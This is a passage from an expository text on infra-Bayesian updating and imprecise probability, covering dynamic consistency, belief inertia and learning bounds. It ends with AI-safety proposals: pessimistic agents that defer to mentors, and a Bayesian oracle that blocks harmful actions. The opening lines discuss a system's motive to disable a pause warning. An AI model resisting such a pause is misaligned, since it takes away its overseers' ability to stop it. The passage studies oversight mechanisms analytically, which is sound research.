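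Dynamic consistency removes the motive to disable the pause but, like planning ahead, doesn't make the system obey the warning. It also makes the system harder to predict from its present situation, because an observer would need to know what the system originally planned, what else it could have done and what it would have earned if the warning had never come.

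## The infra-Bayesian update rule

Machina's rule preserves an agent's whole ranking of plans after an observation, but a credal set usually can't represent the result. Infra-Bayesianism applies the same rule to infradistributions, which can represent it.

### The rule step by step

An infradistribution values a payoff *f* at the minimum of λ × (expected *f* under μ) + *b* over its a-measures, where μ is the distribution, λ the scale and *b* the constant. Suppose the agent learns that an event *L* has occurred, and let *g* be the payoff that its plan would have earned in each state outside *L*. The agent then updates in three steps:

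1. In every a-measure, it deletes the probability outside *L* and leaves the rest as it was. The scale falls from λ to λ × μ(*L*).
2. It adds to the constant the expected payoff from the branches that *L* rules out. This is λ times the expected value of *g* under μ, counting only the states outside *L*.
3. It subtracts one number from all the constants, then multiplies all the scales and constants by one factor. It chooses the two numbers so that a payoff of 0 throughout *L* has the value 0 and a payoff of 1 throughout *L* has the value 1.

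adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, explains why the agent needs both the scale and the constant. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 1/2 and another gave it 1/100. If the agent conditions each of them and puts them back in the set, it loses the information that the first predicted the observation fifty times better. The reduced scales, 1/2 and 1/100, preserve it.

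With the scales alone, however, every continuation would have a value of 0.01 or less under the second distribution, so that distribution would nearly always be the worst case. These values are low only because most of the distribution's payoff came from branches that the observation has ruled out, and the constant adds that payoff back.

The whole update also fits in one formula. Let *V(f)* be the value, before the observation, of receiving *f* in *L* and *g* outside it. Then

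*value of f after L = [V(f) − V(0)] / [V(1) − V(0)]*

With a single distribution, *g* contributes the same amount to all three terms and cancels, which leaves the expected value of *f* given *L*. The rule then reduces to Bayes' rule, and the agent can ignore the other branches. With several distributions, *g* may contribute a different amount under each, so it can change which distribution is the worst case.

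The observation can also be noisy. Each state then has its own probability of producing the observation, and *V* mixes *f* and *g* in that proportion.

### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

The introduction to infra-Bayesianism by Diffractor and Vanessa (Appel and Kosoy) motivates the constants with two environments. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns them no probabilities.

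Saying "tails" after tails raises the agent's expected payoff in COPY and doesn't lower it in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to do that. If it also plans to say "heads" after heads, its expected payoff is 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "tails" after heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, so the best plan is to say "tails" every time.

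Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so conditioning them tells the agent nothing about which one it is in. Either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and an agent that looks only at what can still happen is indifferent. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what its plan would have earned after tails. This is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS:

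| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The worst cases are the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails" as planned. In the last step, it subtracts 0.25 from each value and doubles the result, which makes the two worst cases 0 and 0.5 but keeps their order.

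### Why the ranking survives

Dynamic consistency follows from the formula. *V(0)* and *V(1)* don't depend on *f*, so the new value of every continuation is its old value minus a fixed number, divided by a fixed positive number. The update therefore preserves the agent's ranking of continuations, including ties.

This is stronger than the consistency of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, which ensure only that the best plan remains best. Their impossibility result for maxmin agents doesn't apply here, because the infra-Bayesian agent's updated beliefs are usually not a credal set, even if its initial beliefs were. The updated beliefs also depend on the utility the agent would have received if it had observed something else.

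The formula fails if *V(1)* equals *V(0)*. For a credal set, this happens when *L* is impossible in the worst case, so nothing the agent earns in *L* can raise its plan's guaranteed value. Ordinary conditioning fails similarly when an observation has probability zero.

One might ask why an agent that has seen the coin should defer to its earlier self, which had not. Kosoy replies that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, since nothing forces a person's later beliefs to follow from their earlier ones. Dynamic consistency also suits learning theory, because regret bounds evaluate a policy under the original beliefs. Kosoy accepts that an agent may sometimes have good reason to trust its later self more, for example after finishing a calculation it could not do earlier.

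### The matching coins again

The update also removes the harm from dilation in the earlier example. There, the agent hears whether a fair coin matches a second coin whose chance *r* of heads is unknown, and can then pay 0.4 for a bet that returns 1 if the fair coin landed heads. The agent plans to accept the bet after either message, which gives an expected profit of 0.1 whatever *r* is.

Suppose it hears that the coins match. The bet it would have accepted after a mismatch contributes

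*0.6 × (1 − r)/2 − 0.4 × r/2 = 0.3 − 0.5r*

Accepting now contributes 0.6 × *r*/2 − 0.4 × (1 − *r*)/2 = 0.5*r* − 0.2. Adding this to the other amount, 0.3 − 0.5*r*, gives 0.1 for every *r*. Refusing now contributes nothing, so the total is 0.3 − 0.5*r*, which is −0.2 in the worst case. The agent therefore accepts. The same calculation applies after a mismatch, with *r* and 1 − *r* exchanged, so the agent has no reason to pay to avoid the message.

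Each constant belongs to one value of *r*, so the agent cannot assume a different *r* after each message. A value of *r* that makes the bet bad after a match also makes it good after a mismatch, and the agent takes both effects into account.

### Values that are not prices

The updated values look very odd as prices. Take a free ticket that pays 1 dollar if the fair coin landed heads, and suppose the agent plans to keep it after either message. Before the message, the ticket is worth exactly 50 cents. After a match, *V* is 1/2 for the ticket, 0 for a payoff of 0 and 1/2 for a payoff of 1, so the updated value of the ticket is

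*(1/2 − 0) / (1/2 − 0) = 1*

After a mismatch, the value is also 1. Someone who treated these values as prices would sell the ticket for 51 cents beforehand and buy it back for 99 cents after either message, and so be certain to lose 48 cents. Walley's theory rules out such prices.

The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't make these trades. The value of 1 assumes that the agent still has the ticket in the other branch. If it has sold the ticket for 51 cents and plans not to buy it back, *g* is different. Not buying it back then earns an expected 1 cent for every *r*. Buying it back for 99 cents after a match loses 48.5 cents in the worst case, when *r* = 0, so the agent declines. A plan to buy the ticket back whichever message arrives would lose 48 cents for certain, so the agent would reject it from the start.

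Walley's prices must hold when bets are combined, whereas the infra-Bayesian updated values only have to rank the possible continuations of one plan correctly. An agent can therefore safely use the updated values to choose its next action, but not as prices at which to offer bets to others.

This protection covers only offers that the agent's plan took into account. Suppose the agent holds the free ticket, hears that the coins match, and unexpectedly receives an offer of 90 cents for it. If it assumes that it would have kept the ticket after a mismatch, it refuses, because selling guarantees only 45 cents overall and keeping the ticket guarantees 50. If the buyer would have made the same offer after a mismatch, the agent would have refused that one too, giving up a sure 90 cents for a ticket worth 50. To avoid this, it would have to realise that the offer was coming whether or not the coins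 matched, and recalculate *g*.

### The older rules as special cases

Kosoy credits the update rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), which derives several update rules from axioms about preference. As Pires describes their approach, one fixes an act *h* in advance. After learning *L*, the agent prefers one act to another if, before learning *L*, it would have preferred the first to the second with *h* replacing both acts outside *L*. This is the infra-Bayesian rule with *h* in place of *g*, and different choices of *h* produce the classical rules for credal sets.

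First let *g* be the best possible payoff, 1, and let *f* be a bet that pays 1 if *H* occurs. The lowest value of the combined payoff is 1 minus the upper probability of "*L* and not *H*". Similarly, *V(0)* is 1 minus the upper probability of *L*, and *V(1)* is 1. The formula becomes

*lower probability of H after L = 1 − upper probability of (L and not H) / upper probability of L*

This is Dempster's rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought it suited a pessimist, because the agent assumes it would have received the best prize if *L* had not occurred and so treats *L* as a disappointment.

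If *g* is instead 0, the worst payoff, everything outside *L* drops out and the formula becomes the geometric rule, which divides the lower probability of "*H* and *L*" by the lower probability of *L*.

The generalized Bayes rule corresponds to a constant *g* between these extremes. If *g* equals the price *c* that the rule assigns to a bet, the updated agent is indifferent between the bet and a sure payoff of *c*, as Pires's axiom requires.

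The three prisoners show how much the choice matters. The guard has named B, and a bet pays 1 euro if A dies:

| Payoff if the guard had named C | *V(0)* | *V* of the bet | *V(1)* | Updated value | Equally good sure payoff | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Dempster |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | geometric |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | generalized Bayes |

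In the last row, the updated value is 2/3, but the generalized Bayes price is 1/2. Normalisation stretches the scale unevenly, so a sure payoff of 1/2 also has an updated value of 2/3. To recover the generalized Bayes price, one has to find the sure payoff that the agent considers equally good.

The generalized Bayes rule uses each bet's own price as the constant payoff outside *L*. It therefore ranks two bets using different payoffs there, which is how it can reverse a plan. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule use the same *g* for every bet, but that *g* is rarely what the agent would have earned. Gong and Meng's sure losses for prisoner A come from treating the resulting values as prices after each of the guard's answers. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the payoffs from its own plan, which makes its ranking consistent.

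### What the a-measures add

Gilboa and Schmeidler describe beliefs through preferences between acts. With a-measures, the same rule becomes an operation on a mathematical object that an agent can store and update again. With *g* fixed, updating on one observation and then another gives the same result as updating once on both, so the agent can process its data as it arrives.

This can also keep the computation small. Aryal and colleagues point out that the first two steps turn straight lines into straight lines, so they can't create new corners in the set. If a credal set has five corners, the agent needs to track at most five scaled distributions and their constants, however many observations it makes.

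The agent may also have a prior over several imprecise hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy proved a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for this case. The agent updates each hypothesis separately, then multiplies the hypothesis's prior weight by its *V(1) − V(0)*, which replaces the probability of the observation. If this difference is zero for one hypothesis, the agent discards that hypothesis and continues with the rest.

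### Beliefs that depend on goals

The difference *V(1) − V(0)* depends on *g*, and so do the new weights. Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.9, another puts it between 0.55 and 0.65, and each starts with weight 0.5. The coin lands heads. If the agent would have earned 0 after tails, the differences are the lower probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.55, and the narrow hypothesis's weight rises to 0.58. If the agent would have earned 1 after tails, the differences are the upper probabilities, 0.9 and 0.65, and the narrow hypothesis's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.42.

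These weights therefore measure how much the agent's payoff in the present branch matters under each hypothesis, not how likely the hypothesis is. Two agents with the same original beliefs and data can end up with different weights because they have different goals. If someone changes an agent's goal after it has made observations, its constants and weights are still based on the old goal. To replace them, the agent has to go back to its original beliefs and its record of observations.

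The update also depends on plans for situations that never arose. Suppose that, in the COPY example, the agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails. The constants would then be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would guarantee 0.25 and saying "tails" would guarantee 0, so "heads" would become the right answer.

A real agent may not know what it would have done in other branches. To compute the constants exactly, it needs a complete plan for every branch it has left behind and that plan's expected payoff under every distribution in its set. As adamShimi notes, the update lets an agent make decisions as they come up instead of committing to them all at the start, but it doesn't solve the problem of computing payoffs in the other branches. The constants save the agent from recalculating those payoffs only while its plan for the old branches stays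 the same.

Consistency with a maxmin plan can also make an agent indifferent between a better and a worse task after a favorable event. Suppose a hypothesis doesn't constrain whether a light will turn red or green. After green, the agent can earn at most 0.3, while after red it can choose between tasks worth 0.4 and 0.8. Planning to do either task after red guarantees only 0.3, because the light may turn green. If the light turns red, an agent that conditions every distribution under which red is possible picks the task worth 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent must remain indifferent between the tasks, because its worst case is still the 0.3 it could have earned after green.

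A tie-breaking rule would fix this, as would a prior that gives some weight to a hypothesis under which red has a probability of at least 0.1. With such a prior, each extra unit of payoff after red slightly raises the value of the agent's plan, so the agent prefers the task worth 0.8.

Kosoy has since questioned whether the theory needed a good update rule, and thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice. An agent could avoid updating by choosing a complete policy at the start and following it. For most realistic problems, this would take far too much computation, so some kind of update is still useful.

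### Problems that depend on the policy

In some problems, the environment responds to what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. Under updateless decision theory, an idea from the alignment literature, an agent chooses the policy that looks best at the start and follows it whatever it observes. An infra-Bayesian agent acts this way while still updating, because its constants and scales let it keep judging policies as it would have at the start.

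adamShimi illustrates the role of the scales with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and will take it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. Suppose he predicts correctly 99% of the time. Dying is worth 0 to the agent, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. Once in the city, an agent that conditions on being there compares 0.4 with 0.5 and keeps its money. The infra-Bayesian agent uses the scales to keep track of how likely each policy was to get it there. Paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so it pays.

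The constants matter in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. After heads, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that has seen tails and considers only what can still happen keeps its 100 dollars. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying has an expected gain of 4,950 dollars.

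Diffractor and Vanessa handle this with ordinary environments, which respond only to actions, by using what they call the Nirvana trick. The hypothesis contains one environment for each policy the predictor might foresee. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana. No worst case includes an infinite reward, so the agent only has to consider environments in which the prediction is correct.

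After tails, the constant is 5,000 dollars in the environment where the prediction is payment and 0 in the environment where the prediction is refusal. Paying is worth 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 dollars in the first environment and leads to Nirvana in the second. Refusing leads to Nirvana in the first and is worth 0 in the second. The worst cases are 4,950 dollars for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

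Newcomb's problem doesn't need the update, because the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses. The worst case is a million dollars for taking one box and a thousand for taking both, since Nirvana removes the environments with false predictions. If the predictor is unreliable, the hypothesis can instead specify which outcome distributions are possible under each policy. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the closed box may hold $10 and the open one holds $1. Raising the probability of taking one box by some amount raises the probability of the favourable prediction by 2α − 1 times that amount, where α is the predictor's accuracy. Taking one box is therefore best if 10 × (2α − 1) is greater than 1, so the accuracy must be above 55%.

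Appel and Kosoy proved that their agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over any finite set of such policy-dependent environments, as long as changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. When the set contains only one environment, the agent does exactly what updateless decision theory recommends. The theorem assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis and doesn't show that the agent could learn it.

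When the Nirvana trick uses an infinite reward, the agent must not randomise, because a random choice would have some chance of contradicting any prediction and so would make every environment look infinitely good. Diffractor and Vanessa also consider a finite version in which Nirvana gives the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. This version simplifies the mathematics but covers fewer problems.

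An infinite reward for disproving a prediction doesn't help if the false prediction keeps the agent from disproving it. One example is a hitchhiker whose driver never errs. If the hypothesis includes an environment in which the driver predicts a refusal and leaves the agent in the desert, the agent can't show there that it would have paid, so the worst case is death whatever it plans to do. If there were even a tiny chance that the driver took it to the city anyway, the agent could pay there and reach Nirvana, and the trick would work again. For a perfect driver, the hypothesis has to assign outcomes directly to policies, and the agent then pays.

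## Learning from data with a set of priors

An update rule determines what an agent believes after each observation, but it doesn't guarantee that those beliefs become precise enough to be useful. With a set of priors, whether they do depends on which priors the set contains, and some sets stay as wide as they started no matter how much data arrives.

### A set that never narrows

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. Statisticians often describe beliefs about such a chance with Beta distributions, a family of priors with two parameters. The first, γ, is the probability of heads on the first toss. The second, λ, measures how stubborn the prior is, and works like a number of imaginary tosses that the agent has already seen. After *h* heads in *n* tosses,

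*probability of heads on the next toss = (γλ + h) / (λ + n)*

Laplace's rule is the case γ = 1/2 and λ = 2. As *n* grows, the real tosses outweigh the imaginary ones, so every Beta prior's forecast converges to the true chance.

Now suppose the agent's set contains all the Beta priors, with γ anywhere between 0 and 1 and λ any positive number. Its probability for heads starts as the whole interval (0, 1). After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a prior with γ = 0.005 and λ = 98,000 gives heads a probability of only 0.01. Other priors in the set give every other value between 0 and 1, so the interval is still (0, 1), and it will be (0, 1) after any finite number of tosses. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, stresses that it can happen even though an agent with any single prior from the set would learn. The priors respond to data at different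 speeds, and for any amount of data the set contains some that have barely changed.

Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that excluding the priors that start out nearly certain of heads or tails doesn't solve the problem. For any data and any value inside the starting interval, some Beta prior starts inside the interval and ends at that value, so the interval never shrinks. Suppose γ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000. The prior with γ = 0.44 and λ = 45,000 now gives heads a probability of 0.45. The interval grows to (0.4, 0.9) in this example, because priors with small λ move close to the observed frequency.

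Vallinder thinks that limiting the ratio of imaginary heads, γλ, to imaginary tails, (1 − γ)λ, would allow learning. But this ratio depends only on γ, so the limit is the same restriction on γ as before, and by Vallinder's own theorem it does not allow learning.

### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

The restriction that works is a limit on λ. In 1996 Walley proposed a model that fixes λ at some number *s* and lets only γ vary. The formula above then gives

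*lower probability of heads = h / (n + s)*

*upper probability of heads = (h + s) / (n + s)*

With *s* = 2 and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the interval runs from 7/12 to 9/12. The endpoints are the proportions of heads the agent would have if two more tosses both came up tails or both came up heads. The width of the interval is *s*/(*n* + *s*), so it falls from 1 before any tosses to 1/6 after ten and about 0.002 after a thousand. Walley called this the imprecise Dirichlet model, because Dirichlet distributions extend the Beta family to more than two outcomes. The formulas stay the same, with *h* as the count of the outcome in question.

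Walley's model also solves a puzzle about ignorance that Bradley takes from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. If you divide the possible side lengths into two equal ranges and give each the same probability, the next cube has a probability of 1/2 of having a side of at most 1 metre. If you do the same with four equal ranges of face area, which goes up to 4 square metres, the probability is 1/4. The two answers still differ after some data. If 7 of the first 10 cubes have sides of at most 1 metre, Laplace's rule gives 8/12 with two categories and 8/14 with four. Walley's model gives the interval from 0 to 1 before the data and from 7/12 to 9/12 afterwards, with either division.

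Walley proved that if an agent treats all outcomes alike, and its probabilities don't depend on how the outcomes are divided, it must give each outcome the interval from 0 to 1. An agent that gives every event this interval, including events about several tosses, can't learn anything. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this by assigning the interval to each outcome of a single toss but not to every event about several tosses. With *s* = 2, for example, the probability that the first two tosses differ is at most 1/3. The agent has no idea whether heads or tails is more likely, but it expects tosses of the same coin to resemble each other, so it can learn from them. Walley calls this state near-ignorance.

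The interval shows only how much the forecast depends on γ, and is not a margin of error. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it runs from 0.699 to 0.701, although a coin with a 0.68 chance of heads could easily have produced those results. The choice of *s* also remains open. Bradley thinks it depends on how much risk of error the agent will accept to learn quickly.

### Observations with errors

The model also works well only if the agent sees each outcome correctly. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, studied agents that see outcomes only through an imperfect signal, such as a medical test. They found a condition under which near-ignorance prevents all learning, and showed that ordinary problems meet it, since even a tiny error rate in the signal can be enough.

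Suppose an agent wants to know how common a disease is and uses Walley's model with *s* = 2. Ten people test positive. If the test is never wrong, the lower probability that the next person is ill is 10/12, but if the test is wrong 1% of the time, the lower probability is 0.

This is because the set contains priors that put almost all their probability on nobody being ill. Under the prior with γ = 10⁻²⁰, a population with many ill people is even less likely than ten false positives in a row, which have a probability of 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. This prior therefore gives a probability of about 98% that all ten results were wrong. Priors with a smaller γ change even less, so for any number of positive tests the set contains some that barely change. With a perfect test, a single positive result would prove that some people are ill, and even under these priors the next person's probability of being ill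 would then be at least 1/3.

If γ must instead lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the ten positive tests raise the lower probability to about 0.83. Bradley argues that excluding extreme starting probabilities is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent belief inertia. Bradley is right that it is not sufficient, but it is unnecessary only when observations contain no errors. An agent that sees the world through sensors must limit both parameters, and then it is no longer near-ignorant. Piatti and colleagues accept this conclusion and suggest looking for weak starting beliefs that are stronger than near-ignorance, even if the agent's answers then depend somewhat on how it divides up the possibilities.

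### Does inertia affect every belief?

Vallinder's main argument concerns a reason many philosophers give for using sets of probabilities. James Joyce holds that using a single probability often means assuming more than the evidence supports, so an agent should include every probability function compatible with its evidence. Before the agent has any evidence, that means almost every function. A few principles still apply, such as the rule that an agent should adopt an event's objective chance as its probability when it learns that chance, but they only constrain what the agent should believe once it has learned certain things.

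The agent would have difficulty learning those things. To infer from a coin's symmetry that its chance of heads is 1/2, the agent must know that the coin's size and the time of day don't matter. It would need a physical theory for that, and its probability for any physical theory also starts as the whole interval from 0 to 1. It could ask an expert, but it has no grounds for believing that the person is an expert. Vallinder concludes that such an agent would have a maximally wide interval for every proposition that its evidence neither proves nor disproves.

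Joyce accepts inertia for a coin about which we know nothing, because we then don't know how tosses should change our minds. Bradley agrees that complete ignorance rules out learning, but points out that we are rarely completely ignorant. Someone who tosses a coin repeatedly usually assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter, which excludes many strange priors. Bradley suggests also excluding the Beta priors that evidence moves least, by requiring that some particular amount of evidence raise the lower probability of heads above a chosen positive number. Any such requirement limits λ.

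Vallinder answers that every restriction of this kind goes beyond the evidence, which is also Joyce's objection to precise priors. One could object that precise Bayesians must also explain why very stubborn priors are irrational. Vallinder replies that precise Bayesians are better off, because even a very stubborn Beta prior eventually converges to the true chance, whereas the full set never does.

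This is a strong argument against the view that evidence alone determines the right set of priors. It matters less to an agent's designer, who has to choose the agent's starting beliefs anyway. Vallinder says we can either accept that the starting set is partly a matter of choice or give its members weights that change with the evidence. Infra-Bayesian agents do something like the latter when they shift weight between imprecise hypotheses, although inertia can still occur within a single hypothesis that is too broad.

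Hibshman and Weninger extend the second option by using credal sets about credal sets. They conjecture that if every level contains all possible probability functions, nearly all the functions at the highest levels agree on one uniform distribution over the original set. Their simulations support this. But if the conjecture is right, the agent in effect acquires a single prior, so the method removes inertia by removing most of the imprecision.

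### Long-run averages

So far the coin has had one fixed chance of heads. Under many imprecise hypotheses, the chance can vary within an interval from toss to toss, so there may be no single number to learn. Laws of large numbers for lower previsions describe what an agent can learn from the data in that case.

Gert de Cooman and Enrique Miranda proved such laws for Walley's theory in 2008. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next payoff has a lower expectation of at least *a* and an upper expectation of at most *b*. All payoffs lie within fixed limits. Then for any positive margin ε, the lower probability that the average of the first *n* payoffs lies between *a* − ε and *b* + ε tends to 1. For a coin, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the speed:

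*upper probability that the share of heads is at most a − ε ≤ exp(−2nε²)*

The same limit applies to shares of at least *b* + ε. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) also proves a weak law of large numbers, and connects Walley's theory with one in which a player called Sceptic bets against another called Reality. In betting terms, suppose an agent will always pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and heads come up only 35% of the time. Sceptic can keep selling the agent tickets, staking a small fraction of current capital each time, and grow rich without risking bankruptcy. The sequences that would make Sceptic rich therefore have a low upper probability.

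No stronger result holds in general. Shige Peng showed in 2007, in a related theory of "sublinear expectations", that the average can end up anywhere in the interval. Suppose each payoff has lower expectation *a* and upper expectation *b*, whatever came before. For any bounded continuous function of the average, the lower expectation tends to the function's minimum between *a* and *b*, and the upper expectation tends to its maximum. If a coin's chance of heads can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9 at each toss, the share of heads may settle at any value in that range. It may also never settle, because the chance can switch between 0.4 and 0.9 in longer and longer blocks.

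An agent can learn only a limited amount about an imprecise hypothesis, but data can show that the hypothesis is false. Suppose a hypothesis puts the chance of heads on each toss between 0.55 and 0.65, and at most half of 1,000 tosses land heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most 0.7% under every distribution the hypothesis allows. The agent can also test part of the sequence if it chooses each toss using only earlier results. If the chance of heads alternates between 0.5 and 0.7, the overall share of about 0.6 fits the hypothesis, but the share among the odd-numbered tosses does not.

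Data can't show that the true interval is no wider than it appears. If every test so far has given a share near 0.6, the coin may have a fixed chance of 0.6, or its chance may be able to vary from 0.4 to 0.9 but not have done so yet. The hypotheses "0.55 to 0.65" and "0.4 to 0.9" both fit these results, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. An agent that relies on the narrower one earns more while the pattern lasts, but the data don't guarantee that it will last. If mistakes are reversible, the agent can use the narrower hypothesis until it fails, but it needs some other protection against irreversible mistakes.

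### Discarding what fits badly

Another cure for inertia changes the updating rule instead of the set. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, studies rules that lie between the generalized Bayes rule and updating by maximum likelihood. After observing *E*, the agent conditions a distribution *p* and keeps it only if

*p(E) ≥ ρ × the highest probability of E under any distribution in the set*

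The threshold ρ lies between 0, which gives the generalized Bayes rule, and 1, which gives maximum likelihood. It may depend on *E*, so an agent can use a lower threshold when it trusts the source less. Kovach derives the rule from axioms about preference. Under one of them, if an agent keeps a distribution, it must also keep every other distribution under which the observation was at least as likely.

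The results are not always a compromise between the two extremes. In one of Kovach's examples, an urn holds red, blue and yellow balls, and the credal set consists of three distributions and their mixtures:

| Distribution | Red | Blue | Yellow | Red, given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

After learning that the ball is not yellow, a maxmin agent that keeps every distribution has a probability interval for red from 0.25 to 0.75, so it is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. A maximum-likelihood agent keeps only the first distribution and is also indifferent. An agent with ρ = 1/2 discards the third distribution and the mixtures closest to it, because they made yellow too likely. Its interval for red is 0.30 to 0.75, so it prefers to bet on red.

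The threshold does remove the inertia in the coin example. Suppose the set again contains all the Beta priors, and ρ is 0.1. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the agent discards every prior that made this result much less likely than the best prior did, and its interval for the chance of heads on the next toss runs from about 0.37 to 0.93. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.73. This is much wider than the interval from Walley's model, and it is more like a margin of error, since it consists of the chances that explain the data reasonably well.

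Vallinder objects that thresholds go beyond the evidence, and also raises two technical problems. The first is that an agent that keeps only the distributions giving the observation more than some fixed probability may be left with none. Kovach's rule avoids this because its threshold is relative to the best distribution, which always passes. The second problem, which Kovach's rule shares, is that the order of the evidence can matter. An agent that discards a distribution early on can't recover it if later data favour it, so early evidence counts for too much. Epstein and Schneider used a constant threshold in a 2007 study of long-run learning, but they let the agent test its theories against the whole record each time, so a theory that fails one test can pass a later one.

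Their agent also assumes less about its data, because it allows each observation to come from a different member of a set of possible processes. A theory therefore includes a guess about which process produced each past observation. Even after the agent has learned all it can about the fixed features of its environment, it can't tell which process will produce the next observation.

If every member of the set is precise and false, a threshold can make the agent do worse. In Lanzani's example, the true chance of heads is 0.6 and the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.4. If it keeps both possibilities and all their mixtures, its interval for heads stays at 0.4 to 0.9, and under maxmin it declines to bet. This inertia protects it from a false conclusion. With a threshold of 0.1, after 100 tosses with 60 heads, it is in effect left with only the closest hypothesis, 0.4, and makes the same losing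 bets on tails as an ordinary Bayesian.

### Pessimistic agents and bounds on harm

Two proposals in AI alignment use a similar method, with posterior weights in place of the likelihood threshold. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent with a prior over a countable list of world-models. At each step, the agent selects models in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a number β, such as 0.999. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over these models.

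The true model stays in this set with high probability if β is close enough to 1. Let *w* be the true model's prior weight. By a standard result on betting, Ville's inequality,

*probability that the true model's posterior weight ever falls below δ × w ≤ δ*

The true model can be left out only if its weight is at most 1 − β. If 1 − β is smaller than δ*w*, the agent therefore includes the true model at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With *w* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, β has to exceed 0.9995. A designer who doesn't know how much weight the prior gives the true model can't be sure that a given β is enough, and in a prior over all programs that weight may be extremely small.

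A very pessimistic agent might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand over any step to a mentor, such as a human. They prove that the agent's performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause events of a kind that has never happened before. The data can't distinguish the true world from one identical to it except that such an event would end all reward. If the list contains such worlds with enough weight, the agent takes them into account and avoids the event.

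Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to a safety filter in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The filter estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and can block the action if that probability is too high. Because the true theory is unknown, the filter picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chosen theory eventually predicts at least as much harm as the true one. This is because the true theory's posterior weight eventually exceeds every other theory's, and from then on another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm.

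For data that are not independent, Ville's inequality gives a bound that holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

*true probability of harm ≤ the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm / (δ × w)*

With *w* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the division makes the product 2,000 times larger. The risk can therefore be certified as below 1% only if every theory's product is below 0.000005. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues included such filters in their proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it.

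All these guarantees require the true model to have positive prior weight. Suppose that in Lanzani's example the action is to bet on tails, and harm means that the coin lands heads. The 0.4 hypothesis soon has almost all the posterior weight, so a pessimistic agent with β = 0.999 considers only that hypothesis. The cautious theory is also the 0.4 hypothesis, so both approaches put the probability of harm at 0.4 when it is actually 0.6. Raising β helps only for a while, because the weight of the 0.9 hypothesis keeps shrinking.

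Using imprecise hypotheses might allow a partly correct one to have positive weight, but the proofs need each hypothesis to give the data a single probability, and an imprecise hypothesis gives a range. Infra-Bayesian updating assigns weights to imprecise hypotheses, but those weights depend on the agent's goal and can't simply replace a posterior probability in a bound on harm.

### Credal learning theory

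Machine learning has a version of this problem, since a system often receives data that differ from its training data. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) starts with several training sets, each from a different distribution. The learner uses them to build a credal set of distributions that might produce the next batch of data. One method fits a distribution to each training set, applies Huber contamination to each distribution, and takes all mixtures of the results.

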